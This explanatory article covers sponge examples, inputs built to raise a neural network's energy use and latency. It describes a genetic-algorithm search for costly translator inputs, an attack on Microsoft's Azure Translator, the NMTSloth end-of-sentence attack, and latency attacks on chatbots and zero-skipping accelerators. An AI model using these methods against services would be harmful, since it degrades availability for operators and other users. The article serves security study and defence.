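# Sponge examples and hardware-dependent energy attacks on neural networks

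## What a sponge example is and why inputs of equal size can differ in cost

A sponge example is an input that an attacker builds to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. A sponge text has no more characters than an ordinary one, and a sponge image has no more pixels, each within the permitted range of values. The network still returns an answer, which may even be correct, and the harm is the extra energy or time needed to compute it. The name refers to the way such an input soaks up energy.

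The attack works because inference, the running of a trained network on an input to get a result, can take very different amounts of work for two inputs of the same size. The energy gap is the difference between average and worst-case energy use over inputs of the same size. Latency, the time from submitting an input to receiving the result, has a similar gap, largely for the same reasons. Engineers tend to plan around the average. A phone maker may use it to estimate battery life, a cloud provider to set a price per query, and the designer of a driving system to work out how fast the car can react. Someone who can send inputs that take far more energy or time than average can disrupt any of these plans.

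Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao, Daniel Bates, Nicolas Papernot, Robert Mullins and Ross Anderson, most of them at the University of Cambridge, introduced the term "sponge example" in a preprint of June 2020. They revised it in May 2021 and presented it that year at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P). The first abstract of *Sponge Examples* (2020) claimed a rise in energy use by a factor of 10 to 200 for "established vision and language models". The revised *Sponge Examples* (2021) reports a factor of about 30 for language models and an increase of only 1 to 3 per cent for image classifiers, the latter on a simulated chip. Their conference slides give the largest increases for language tasks as about 30 times the energy and 27 times the time. The revised figures are the ones to use, although the preprint's public listing still shows the old abstract beside the new text.

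A group at Purdue University had independently reached part of the idea. In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) described inputs that raise the running time and energy use of image classifiers on hardware that does less work when values are zero. The journal received their manuscript in April 2020, about seven weeks before the first sponge preprint appeared. Names for these attacks still vary. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a recent survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), uses "latency attack" for the whole family and lists "energy-latency attack", "sponge attack" and "slowdown attack" among its other names.

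### How it differs from other attacks

Computer security researchers distinguish attacks on confidentiality (learning what should stay secret), integrity (making a system do the wrong thing) and availability (keeping people from timely and reliable use of a system). The best-known attack on neural networks, the adversarial example, targets integrity. It is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), the US standards institute NIST classifies energy-latency attacks as attacks on availability.

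The two are made with many of the same techniques, since in both cases an attacker can adjust an input step by step towards a target, but the targets differ. Krithivasan and colleagues required the network to give the altered image the same label as the original, and they kept the alteration small so that nobody inspecting the image or the label would notice anything wrong. As Gu and colleagues point out, a monitor that tracks only accuracy may then miss the attack. A sponge example does not have to be disguised, however. Many of the texts that Shumailov and colleagues evolved look like gibberish, which may not matter to an attacker who only wants to tie up an automatic service.

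An older way to attack a service's availability is to flood its server with requests or send oversized ones, and operators respond by limiting how many requests or bytes each user may send. A sponge example makes a single request of normal size use more energy, so it can stay within both limits. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that rate limits are not enough to protect a service. That is right for an attacker who already has a good sponge example, but less clear for one who still has to find it by trial and error, which takes many queries. Their analysis assumes that nothing restricts the number of queries, whereas a rate limit may slow the search.

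In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model itself before anyone uses it. One common aim is to lower accuracy across the board. Vassilev and colleagues count this as an attack on availability too, which makes sense: a model that is wrong most of the time is of no more use than one that never replies. A sponge example leaves the trained model as it is and acts only through the input. (Sponge poisoning, a later variant, tampers with training in order to raise the cost of ordinary inputs.)

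The attack most similar to sponge examples comes from outside machine learning. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) studied hash tables, which programs commonly use to store and look up data. A hash table has many buckets, and a short formula called the hash function computes which bucket each item belongs in. If the items spread evenly, adding one takes about the same time however full the table is, so adding *n* items takes time proportional to *n*. An attacker who knows the formula can pick items that all land in one bucket. To check for duplicates, the program then compares each new item with every earlier one, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about five billion for 100,000 items.

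Crosby and Wallach tried this on two versions of the programming language Perl that used different hash functions. For each version they computed roughly 100,000 colliding strings of 24 characters. A version of Perl took about two seconds to load the strings computed for the other version and almost two hours to load those computed for itself. The two sets were nearly the same size, so the experiment effectively shows an energy gap, although it measured time.

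The parallel between hash tables and neural networks is close but imperfect. A hash table's worst case can be proved from its algorithm. Nobody has such a proof for the energy use of a large language model, so researchers search for inputs that use a lot of energy. Gu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively established, and describe most published attacks as finding resource-intensive inputs. A measured sponge result is, strictly, a lower bound on the worst case. The remedies also differ. Crosby and Wallach could recommend universal hashing, which picks a hash function that an attacker cannot predict and takes about as much computation as ordinary hashing. A neural network that runs faster on some inputs than on others has no equally efficient substitute. Krithivasan and colleagues note that a designer who builds for the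 attacked case essentially loses the benefit of the optimisation.

### What the attacker knows

How an attacker finds a sponge example depends on what they can see of the target. Shumailov and colleagues consider three situations.

- A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. Such an attacker can calculate in advance how much work an input will cause.
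- A black-box attacker knows neither, but can query the network at will and measure how long it takes or how much energy it uses. Any user of an online translator with a stopwatch is roughly in this position.
- A blind attacker can do none of this, and has to send inputs made on some other model in the hope that they work on the target too.

In all three situations, the attacker only supplies inputs, has no physical access to the machine and cannot reprogram it. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the target processes one input at a time on a single processor. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since inputs processed together could affect one another.

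NIST's terms differ somewhat from these. Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge of the system, who may or may not have query access, so the term also covers the blind attacker. They add a grey-box attacker, who might know the architecture but not the parameters. They also describe energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access. The evidence supports this for language models, but less strongly for image classifiers, because the 1 to 3 per cent that Shumailov and colleagues report comes from white-box attacks.

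### The energy equation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products and passes a result on. The energy for one pass through the network depends mainly on how many of these arithmetic operations the processor carries out and how often it has to fetch numbers from memory or write them back. To see which parts of the bill an attacker can reach, Shumailov and colleagues start from the standard expression for the energy that a chip consumes:

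*E* = (*P*<sub>static</sub> + *P*<sub>dynamic</sub>) × *t*

*P*<sub>dynamic</sub> = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

A chip draws static power even when idle, because a little current always leaks through its transistors. This leakage depends on the temperature *T*. Dynamic power charges and discharges the circuits as they switch. Here *α* is the activity, the share of the circuitry at work; *C* is the circuit's capacitance; *V* is the supply voltage; *f* is the clock frequency, in cycles per second; and *t* is the running time.

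An attacker who can only send inputs can still change activity and time, because both depend on the number of operations and memory accesses, which varies with the input. The attacker cannot directly control capacitance or voltage, and can affect temperature and frequency only indirectly. Heavy work heats the chip, and the chip's power management may then lower the clock frequency to cool it.

This slowing down, known as throttling, limits the power drawn at any one moment, but not necessarily the energy used for the whole job. A task of *N* clock cycles takes *N*/*f* seconds. Multiplying that by the dynamic power cancels the frequency, which leaves *α* × *C* × *V*² × *N*. A slower clock by itself therefore saves no dynamic energy, and the chip draws static power for longer. Chips usually lower the voltage at the same time, which reduces energy use. In the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues,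 the longer running time outweighed this saving, and throttling raised the total energy.

Increasing the running time can also raise energy use more than increasing the activity can. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip draws 50 watts of static power and 100 watts of dynamic power and takes one second to process an ordinary input, using 150 joules. Doubling the time doubles both parts, for a total of 300 joules. Doubling the activity over the same time doubles only the dynamic part, for a total of 250 joules. Activity also can't increase once the circuit is fully busy, while running time is limited only by whatever cutoff the operator sets.

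### More steps or fewer zeros

Shumailov and colleagues offer two hypotheses for how an input of fixed size can increase activity and time. The first is that some inputs make the network take more computation steps.

A language model does not work on characters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model reads and writes in these units. Common words usually become one token each, while unfamiliar strings break into many. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a word for the fear of being forgotten:

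- "Athazagoraphobia" (16 characters) becomes *ath*, *az*, *agor*, *aphobia*: 4 tokens.
- "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" (16 characters) breaks up into single characters: 16 tokens.

The two inputs are equal in length by the usual measure, but the second gives the network four times as many units to process. The output can add much more work. Many language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token. If an odd input pushes a translator into answering in 200 tokens instead of 10, it makes 200 passes instead of 10. Each pass also has to take account of everything read and written so far.

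The second hypothesis concerns zeros. The number that a unit inside the network outputs for a given input is its activation. In many networks a unit passes its sum through a function called ReLU, for rectified linear unit, defined as max(0, *x*): positive numbers go through unchanged and every negative number becomes exactly zero. The share of activations that are not zero is the activation density, and the share that are zero is the activation sparsity. Since anything multiplied by zero is zero, a processor can leave out the multiplications that involve these activations, or avoid moving them to and from memory, without changing the result. This is zero-skipping. Take a layer of four units and two inputs of the same size:

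- One input gives the sums −2, 3, −1, 4. ReLU turns them into 0, 3, 0, 4, and a zero-skipping chip needs 2 multiplications for each unit in the next layer.
- The other gives 1, 3, 2, 4. ReLU changes nothing, and the chip needs 4.

A network's parameters can also contain zeros. An input cannot remove these, because they stay in the same places whatever the input is. Krithivasan and colleagues distinguish them from zeros among the activations, which change with the input even when nobody is attacking. Across 500 ordinary small photographs, they found that the sparsity of one image classifier varied by nearly 6 per cent, and its running time on Cnvlutin, an accelerator design that skips zeros, by nearly 10 per cent. An accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Engineers call an accelerator chip built only for this kind of computation an ASIC (application-specific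 integrated circuit).

Zeros save energy only where hardware or software takes advantage of them. A processor that carries out every multiplication does four for each line of the example above, so skipping creates no difference in energy use between the two inputs. Gu and colleagues caution that the standard software for graphics processors (GPUs), on which much of machine learning runs, generally does not skip scattered zeros. Extra tokens, by contrast, add work on practically any machine.

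The gain from removing zeros is also limited. If a share *d* of the activations is non-zero for ordinary inputs, an input that leaves no zeros multiplies the skippable work by 1/*d*. A network with half its activations at zero can at most double that part of its work, and the energy it spends on everything else does not grow. The mathematics of the network sets no comparable limit on the number of output tokens, which is capped only by the configured maximum length. Even before any measurement, one would therefore expect larger increases in models that write text.

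## Longer sequences in language models

Shumailov and colleagues obtained their largest increases by attacking machine translators built on Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Such a translator processes the source sentence once and then generates the translation one token at a time, so its computation depends mainly on the number of input and output tokens. An attacker can increase both even without lengthening the input text.

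### Where the work grows

A sentence goes through five steps on its way to becoming a translation.

1. Software separates punctuation from words and standardises the characters, at almost no cost.
2. A tokeniser, which often uses a method called byte-pair encoding, cuts the words into tokens. This step fixes the number of tokens read.
3. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each token into a list of numbers and processes the whole sentence. The work grows with the number of tokens read.
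4. Another part, the decoder, makes one pass for each output token and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each pass costs a little more than the last, because the text written so far keeps growing.
5. The decoder repeats step 4 until it produces a special end-of-sentence token or reaches a maximum length set in advance. Software then joins the tokens into text.

Spelling strongly affects step 2. One wrong letter raises the token count of "Athazagoraphobia" from 4 to 7, since "Athazagoraphpbia" is split into *ath*, *az*, *agor*, *aph*, *p*, *bi*, *a*. The slash-separated version of the word has 16 tokens, one per character, so the attacker would gain little more by changing its spelling.

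Step 5 gives an attacker more room to lengthen the sequence. The decoder learned when to end a translation from ordinary sentence pairs, so the end-of-sentence token may never become likely after a string of gibberish. If it doesn't, the decoder runs until it reaches the maximum length.

A simplified formula shows how the two numbers combine. If the model reads *m* tokens and writes *n*, the work is roughly

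*W* ≈ *a* × *m* + *b* × *n* + *c* × (*m* × *n* + *n*²/2)

where *a* is the cost of reading a token, *b* is the fixed cost of a decoder pass, and *c* is the extra cost, within a pass, of taking one earlier token into account. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and *c* is 0.001 (invented values). Reading 4 tokens and writing 5 costs about 9 units. Reading 16 and writing 200 costs about 239, of which 200 come from the fixed cost of the passes, 23 from looking back at earlier tokens and 16 from reading.

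Shumailov and colleagues describe the increase in energy as quadratic because it depends on the product of the input and output lengths. Gu and colleagues treat text generation as linear in the number of output tokens. They note that software usually keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory (the key-value cache), so the computation for one more pass grows only in proportion to the text so far. The two groups disagree about the size of *c* relative to *b* in the formula. The linear description is probably close enough for sentences of up to a few hundred tokens.

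Shumailov and colleagues also say that an attacker can manipulate the size of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. But in a trained Transformer every embedding has the same fixed length, so the attacker can only change how many embeddings there are.

### Breeding an expensive text

An attacker can calculate which way to nudge each pixel of an image. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because letters and token counts change only in whole steps. Shumailov and colleagues therefore searched for sponge texts with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding.

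The program starts with a pool of random texts of the permitted length and scores each one by how much energy or time the model uses to process it. It keeps the highest-scoring 10 per cent as parents. To make a new text, it joins the left half of one parent to the right half of another, sometimes swaps the two halves, and then changes some parts at random. In the paper's example, the parents "availability" and "exploitation" contribute *avail* and *tation*, and a random change turns *tation* into *nation*. The new texts form the next pool, and the program scores them again.

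The search soon began to break words into more tokens by putting backslashes into the texts. Where two halves met, two characters could end up next to each other without a backslash between them, which made the text a little less effective. Swapping the halves at random solved this problem and slightly improved the results.

The main experiments used pools of 1,000 texts for 1,000 rounds, or about a million scorings for each result. This was more than the search needed, since almost all the searches levelled off within 100 rounds, and in a trial with pools of 100 to 900 texts, the larger pools did only marginally better. A pool of 100 texts run for 100 rounds still takes 10,000 scorings, which is a lot of queries to a service that limits them.

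The white-box and black-box versions of the attack differ only in how they score texts. The white-box version uses an estimated number of operations, which is always the same for the same text, while the black-box version uses measured time or energy, which varies from run to run. Shumailov and colleagues compared the two on an English–French translator. Black-box searches guided by either time or energy found texts that took more time or energy to translate, without any knowledge of the network. Texts evolved to take a long time also took more energy to process on a simulated chip.

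For a given job, energy was a steadier signal than running time because a graphics processor switches between performance modes as it heats up and cools down, and a faster mode draws more power for a shorter time. However, an attacker who is a customer of an online service can time its replies but usually can't measure the energy it uses.

### Results for reading and translating

Shumailov and colleagues tested RoBERTa and four translation models from FairSeq, an open-source toolkit. RoBERTa gives a short answer about a text and does not generate output token by token. The researchers ran it on three standard tasks: determining whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one statement follows from another (MNLI), and which noun a pronoun refers to (WSC). The table gives some of their results on a graphics processor as multiples of the values for ordinary text. The sponge texts come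 from the white-box search, and input size means the number of characters, as in the paper.

| Task | Input size | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge text | Time, sponge text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| CoLA | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| MNLI | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.30 |
| WSC | 15 | 3.15 | 8.89 | 5.51 |
| WSC | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
| English–French (WMT14) | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
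| English–German (WMT16) | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
| English–German (WMT18) | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
| English–Russian (WMT19) | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

The multiples are safer to use than the absolute times. The paper labels the times behind this table as milliseconds, but an ordinary CoLA sentence would then draw 143 kilowatts (2.9 joules in 0.02 milliseconds) on a card limited to 250 watts. The figures make sense in seconds, the unit the paper gives for similar measurements elsewhere. Absolute values also depend heavily on the machine. In some black-box experiments, energy and time differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations.

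Sponge examples have little effect on CoLA and MNLI, and random strings do nearly as well as evolved ones. This would be expected if the extra energy went only to reading more tokens, since almost any gibberish splits into many tokens. The model also uses a large fixed amount of energy, which dilutes the effect. On the simulated chip, the energy used by the CoLA sponge texts rises almost linearly from size 15 to size 50, and extrapolating the line to size zero gives about 85 per cent of the energy used at size 15. This suggests that an attacker can affect only a small part of the energy used when the text is short.

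Longer sponge texts also increased energy more than time. At size 50, CoLA took about twice the energy but only 1.27 times as long. A graphics processor can work on many input tokens at once, so the extra tokens probably occupied circuits that would otherwise have been idle. In the energy equation, activity rose more than running time. In translation, where each output token has to wait for the one before it, energy and time increase by much closer factors.

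The increase on WSC is harder to explain. RoBERTa writes no text here either, yet its energy use rises by a factor of 26.64. The number of tokens read can't account for this, because the same model only doubles its energy use on CoLA at the same input size. Shumailov and colleagues don't discuss the difference. It may come from how the task presents text to the model. For instance, RoBERTa might have to score a sentence again for every noun that the pronoun could refer to.

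Random strings raised the energy use of the WMT18 English–German translation model by only 36 per cent, while strings of the same size bred by the search raised it by a factor of nearly 31. Random text gives the attacker more input tokens and perhaps somewhat longer output. The attacker needs a search to find text that makes the model produce very long output, and even 1,000 rounds of searching reached a factor of only 4.32 on the English–French model.

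### Sending the same texts to another model

A blind attacker can't run this search on the target. To simulate one, Shumailov and colleagues bred texts on the WMT16 English–German translator and sent them to the other three translators. They measured time and energy on a graphics processor and an ordinary processor (CPU), and estimated energy with the chip simulator.

All these measurements were between 1.64 and 3.27 times as high for the transferred texts as for ordinary ones. For white-box sponge texts, run on the model on which they had evolved, they were between 26 and 43 times as high. The WMT18 model translates English into German, as does the model on which the transferred texts evolved, yet those texts raised its energy use on the graphics processor by a factor of only 1.75, less than on the French and Russian models.

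Shumailov and colleagues call the increase significant, and an operator would certainly notice if a service suddenly used two or three times its normal energy. But random strings had done about as well. In the earlier experiment, they raised the energy use of the same three targets by factors of 2.72, 1.36 and 2.76, compared with 2.81, 1.75 and 2.68 for the transferred texts. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used separate baselines, but it suggests that mostly the inefficient spelling carries over to a new model, and that the strings that make a translation model produce long outputs are largely specific to that model. A blind attacker may therefore gain little from evolving texts on a different model.

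Moving to different hardware weakened the attack much less. The same white-box texts multiplied energy use by 40.94 on the graphics processor, 33.61 on the CPU and 35.62 in the simulator.

### Microsoft's Azure Translator

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Translator, without knowing what model or hardware it used. They fixed the input at 50 characters, although the service accepted up to 10,000, and scored each text by its response time. They evolved a pool of 500 texts for 50 rounds and ran this process four times in a row, scoring 100,000 texts. Including tests, they made about 200,000 queries.

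All four runs found texts that took far longer to translate than ordinary ones. The slowest took about 6 seconds, compared with a reported average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text, which is the source of the factor of 6,000 in the paper's abstract. Some of the 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long, so the mechanism was evidently the same as in the laboratory. Azure also gave these outputs confidence scores above 0.9, so a filter that relied on the score would have let them through.

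The 6-second response time is better supported than the factor of 6,000. The delay appeared both on the requesting server's clock and in the times that Azure reported. But the baseline of 1 millisecond looks too low. The paper's own translators needed about 0.05 to 0.3 seconds for an ordinary sentence on a graphics processor, and a message between two servers on the same continent often takes longer than a millisecond just to arrive. If ordinary text took 0.1 seconds, the factor would be 60.

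Nobody measured Azure's energy use. Shumailov and colleagues infer from their laboratory results that it also rose by a factor in the thousands, but the largest energy increase they measured for any model was by a factor of about 41. A cloud service can also respond slowly without using much energy, such as when a request waits in a queue.

The response times rose and fell from round to round, which the authors hadn't seen on their own machines. They suspect that Azure was caching earlier translations. If so, a sponge text would be slow only the first time. That would make the attack more laborious, because the search would have to keep finding new texts and an attacker couldn't just resend one that worked.

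The researchers paid for the service, sent one text at a time and ran the experiment at night, when cooling is easier. They then notified Microsoft and shared a draft of the paper. Together with Microsoft, they added sponge examples to a catalogue of machine learning attacks maintained by MITRE, a US research organisation.

### What sets the size of the factor

The laboratory results may help explain why the factor for three of the translators is close to 30. On the simulated chip, the energy used for ordinary sentences varied considerably, with a standard deviation between roughly a fifth and a third of the average for each model. For these three translators, the energy used for sponge texts hardly varied at all. The three models were trained separately, yet their averages were within 4 per cent of each other, between 47,900 and 49,600 millijoules, with a standard deviation of at most 0.06.

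These outputs most likely all ran on until they reached the same maximum length, though Shumailov and colleagues don't give this explanation. It is less likely that 1,000 rounds of breeding filled the pool with near-copies of a single text, because the sponge texts for the English–French model were bred in the same way and their energy use still varied, with a standard deviation of 166 millijoules on an average of about 8,500. That model's outputs probably ended on their own, well short of any limit.

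Shumailov and colleagues ran the white-box attack on the WMT16 English–German translator twice, once for 1,000 rounds and once for 100. The simulated energy of the sponge texts was almost identical, at 48,446 millijoules in one run and 48,447 in the other. The ratio of that energy to the energy of ordinary sentences was higher in the shorter run, at 35.62 compared with 30.83, because the ordinary sentences in that run used less energy.

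FairSeq's text generator stops after 200 tokens by default. If that setting applied here, each output token used about 242 millijoules. An ordinary sentence, at 1,572 millijoules, then used as much energy as six or seven output tokens, which is a plausible length for 15 characters of input. The factor by which energy use increased is roughly the maximum output length divided by the ordinary output length, or 200 divided by 6.5, which is about 31.

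To see how developers set the maximum output length in practice, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, collected 1,455 public translation models from Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing models. Of the 1,400 that stated a maximum, 1,370 set it between 500 and 600 tokens. None set a time limit, which would depend on the hardware. Ordinary translations are much shorter. In a large collection of United Nations documents, half of the English translations from French had at most 24 tokens, and the longest had 97. Developers choose a high limit as a safeguard against endless loops and expect the model to produce the end-of-sentence token long before reaching it.

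Chen and colleagues then built a white-box attack aimed directly at that token. Their program, also called NMTSloth, starts from an ordinary sentence and calculates which of its tokens most affect the quantity

*f* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>end</sup> + *p*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>chosen</sup>)

where *n* is the number of output positions, *p*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>end</sup> is the probability of the end-of-sentence token at position *i*, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>chosen</sup> is the probability of the token that the model currently puts there. Reducing the end-of-sentence probability makes the model less likely to stop. The other term is there because each output token affects what follows, so pushing the model off its present translation may also postpone the end. The program tries small changes to the most influential tokens, such as an inserted letter or a substituted word, and keeps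 the version with the longest output. One inserted letter, a "b" in a German sentence, raised the running time of a public translator from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds, a factor of 23.

They tested three translators on 1,000 sentences each, with one to three changes per sentence. The largest average effects fit the idea that the maximum length matters:

- The Helsinki-NLP translator, with a limit of 512 tokens, made up to 40 times as many decoder passes.
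- Google's T5, with a limit of 200, made up to 4.3 times as many.
- A translator from the research institute AllenAI, also with a limit of 200, made up to 2.3 times as many.

The comparison is imperfect because the models and their ordinary output lengths also differ. The Helsinki-NLP translator could average 40 times as many passes with a limit of 512 only if its ordinary outputs averaged fewer than 13 tokens, so short sentences contributed to the large factor. T5 reached 4.3 with two changes and had the same value with three, as expected if its outputs had already reached the limit.

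The abstract of *NMTSloth* reports that a single change increases latency by 85 to 3,153 per cent. At the upper end, latency is about 32 times the original. Some results fall below this range, including a 27 per cent increase from inserting one character on the AllenAI translator.

The extra work comes from keeping the model from stopping, whether or not the words it writes are correct. Chen and colleagues compared their attack with four existing methods for finding inputs that a translation model gets wrong. Those methods raised the number of passes by at most about 20 per cent on average, and sometimes lowered it.

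In a test on a Samsung phone, T5 translated one sentence 300 times and used less than 1 per cent of the battery. A slightly altered version of the sentence used 30 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the server results. The sentence has 29 words, so an ordinary translation should need about 30 tokens or more, and a limit of 200 tokens would let the output grow only about sevenfold. The phone's battery reading may have been too coarse to measure the ordinary sentence, or something besides output length may have increased the energy use. The test shows that the altered sentence drains the battery faster, but the factor of 30 needs to be replicated because it comes from one sentence on one phone.

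### From translators to chatbots

Attacks on chatbots and other large language models largely work by the same mechanism. Gu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to 2026, describe prompts that make a model write many times more than usual, up to its configured limit. Attackers can also lengthen the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. The survey cites a report of a harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In vision-language models, which take images as input and reply in text, an altered image can have the same effect without being larger than the original. These attacks do not require hardware that skips zeros. The extra work can also slow down other customers whose requests share the same processors and memory.

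## When hardware saves energy on zeros

An image classifier gives an attacker no output to lengthen. Software usually crops or scales every picture to one fixed size, and the network then goes through the same list of multiplications whatever the picture shows. To make a picture use more energy, an attacker has to remove zeros from the activations, on a machine that would otherwise have saved work on them. The argument that such a picture costs more has four premises:

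1. The input leaves fewer zeros than ordinary inputs do.
2. The system skips work when an activation is zero.
3. The skipped work makes up a sizeable share of the total energy.
4. Ordinary inputs leave enough zeros for their loss to matter.

If any of these is false, the attack adds no energy or too little to matter. The attacker controls only how dense the activations become. The designers of the network, chip and software decide the rest in advance, and their choices vary widely between platforms.

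### How accelerators skip zeros

Most of the multiplications in an image classifier happen in its convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and use each activation many times. In networks with ReLU, a large share of these activations is zero. In *Cnvlutin*, Albericio, Judd and colleagues (2016) ran six classifiers on 1,000 photographs and found that 44 per cent of the activations entering these multiplications were zero, ranging from 37 to 50 per cent across the networks. The share hardly changed between photographs, but the positions of the zeros did. No unit was zero for every photograph, and only 0.6 per cent of units were zero with a probability of 99 per cent. To skip the multiplications by zero, a chip therefore has to find the zeros while it runs.

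Eyeriss, a chip that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed and had manufactured, saves energy on zeros. Chen (2017), in *Eyeriss*, describes how each of its 168 processing elements records which incoming activations are zero. For each zero, the element does not read the matching weight (the parameter it would have multiplied) from its local memory, and the multiplier's circuits do not switch. This technique, called gating, cut the power of a processing element by 45 per cent. It does not save time, because the clock cycle still passes.

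Eyeriss also compresses the activations it stores in DRAM, the main memory on separate chips. It stores the length of each run of zeros in 5 bits, followed by the next non-zero value in 16 bits. The sequence 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, 5 becomes (2, 7), (3, 5) and takes 42 bits, instead of 112 with every value stored in 16 bits. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, compression removed nearly 30 per cent of the DRAM accesses for activations in the first convolutional layer and nearly 75 per cent in the fifth, where more activations are zero. The chip stops calculating while it moves activations to or from DRAM, so fewer accesses also save a little time.

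The format increases traffic when there are few zeros. Three pairs fill a 64-bit word, so each non-zero value takes up about 21 bits instead of 16. By this arithmetic, compression breaks even when a quarter of the activations are zero. With no zeros, it increases traffic by a third.

Cnvlutin saves more time. Albericio and colleagues based it on DaDianNao, an earlier accelerator whose multipliers work in lockstep. Suppose one lane of multipliers receives the activations 1, 0, 3 and a second receives 0, 2, 4. In lockstep they need three cycles, and none can be skipped because at least one lane has a nonzero value in each. Cnvlutin lets the lanes move independently. When a layer writes out its results, the circuitry drops the zeros and stores each remaining value with its original position, counted from zero. The first lane then receives (1, 0), (3, 2) and the second receives (2, 1), (4, 2).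 Each lane uses the positions to fetch the right weights, and both finish in two cycles.

In simulation, the six networks ran 1.37 times as fast on average, and the chip drew 7 per cent less power. Removing 44 per cent of the multiplications could have made them at most about 1.8 times as fast (1/0.56). The gain was smaller because Cnvlutin doesn't speed up the first layer, and lanes that finish early have to wait for the others. The design also gives up any saving in memory space so that it can still read memory in wide blocks and share the work among the lanes. *Cnvlutin2* (Judd, Delmas and colleagues, 2017) later proposed storing only the activations that matter.

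Albericio and colleagues report a 1.47-fold improvement in the energy-delay product, which is energy multiplied by time. Judging by their figures for speed and power, this appears to be the improvement in energy alone. Dividing the speedup of 1.37 by the relative power of 0.93 gives 1.47, and multiplying by 1.37 again gives 2.02, close to the 2.01 they report for energy multiplied by the square of the time. If so, the design uses about 32 per cent less energy.

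SCNN (Parashar, Rhu and colleagues, 2017), a design mostly by researchers at NVIDIA, skips zeros among the weights as well. Each processing element takes four non-zero weights and four non-zero activations at a time, multiplies every weight by every activation, and sends the 16 products to the outputs they belong to. Weights and activations stay compressed both in DRAM and on the chip. In simulation, SCNN was 2.7 times as fast and 2.3 times as energy-efficient as a comparable dense chip, which carries out every multiplication.

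An attacker can't undo all of these savings, because some come from weights that are zero whatever the input. Parashar and colleagues had first pruned their networks, setting small weights to zero and retraining the rest. Suppose that 50 per cent of the weights and 40 per cent of the activations are non-zero. SCNN then carries out 20 per cent of the multiplications. An input that makes every activation non-zero raises this to 50 per cent, which is 2.5 times the work but still half of what a dense chip does. The headline factors of 2.7 and 2.3 are therefore a poor estimate of how much of the savings an input can remove.

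Parashar and colleagues also simulated the dense chip with two simple additions, gating and compressed DRAM traffic, similar to those in Eyeriss. These doubled its energy efficiency without making it faster. A chip with far simpler circuitry can thus achieve most of SCNN's energy saving, which makes the second premise more plausible for commercial hardware than SCNN's complexity would suggest.

### Hardware that multiplies zeros anyway

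A graphics processor runs its threads in groups, usually of 32, that carry out the same instruction at the same time. As in DaDianNao, a zero in one position saves nothing unless all its neighbours can skip too. If half of the activations were zero, independently of each other, all 32 would be zero about once in four billion cases. Software for sparse matrices avoids this by storing only the non-zero values, but Albericio and colleagues point out that the usual formats store a lot of extra information for each value and suit matrices with around 99 per cent zeros. An image classifier's activations contain far fewer zeros, which may be why standard GPU software generally doesn't skip them.

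Google's machine-learning chips, called TPUs, pass numbers through a fixed grid of multipliers in step with the clock. Shumailov and colleagues cite TPUs as hardware that does not exploit sparsity, and call for research into how much such differences between platforms matter.

Some GPU software gets around the lockstep by skipping whole channels (sheets of activations), choosing the least important ones for each picture. Energy use can then depend on the input, unless the software always keeps the same number of channels. To raise it, an attacker would have to make the software keep more channels, which is a different task from turning scattered zeros into small numbers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that their sponge images work only against hardware that exploits fine-grained sparsity, meaning individual zeros.

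NVIDIA's GPUs can skip zeros through a feature called 2:4 sparsity, but it applies to weights. Before deployment, the developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. The GPU stores the remaining two with their positions, selects the two matching activations and does half the multiplications. The number of multiplications doesn't depend on the activations' values, so it is the same for a black picture, a photograph and a sponge image, and no input can reduce the saving. The same would be true if a developer imposed the pattern on activations, because the GPU would always process exactly two in four.

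Software running on a CPU can check whether an activation is zero before using it. The check takes time, so it is worthwhile only when a zero saves a lot of work, as it does when a program multiplies a list of activations by a table of weights. Each activation is multiplied by a whole column of the table, and if the activation is zero, the program can skip both loading that column from memory and multiplying by it. With 10,000 units in the next layer, one zero saves 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 loads. Some CPU software skips zeros this way, so an input that produces fewer zeros gives it more work. An ordinary dense program goes through the whole table regardless, so such an input doesn't add to its work.

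The same method can work on a GPU when it handles one request at a time, because a skipped column is a large enough block. On a busy server, which processes many users' requests together, the savings shrink even without an attack, because the program has to load a column if any request in the batch needs it. If eight requests each had zeros in 90 per cent of positions, independently of one another, only 43 per cent of positions would be zero in all eight.

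### Activation functions that rarely give zero

All of this assumes a network that produces exact zeros. Many current language models use GELU or SiLU in place of ReLU. These are smooth functions:

GELU(*x*) = *x* × Φ(*x*)

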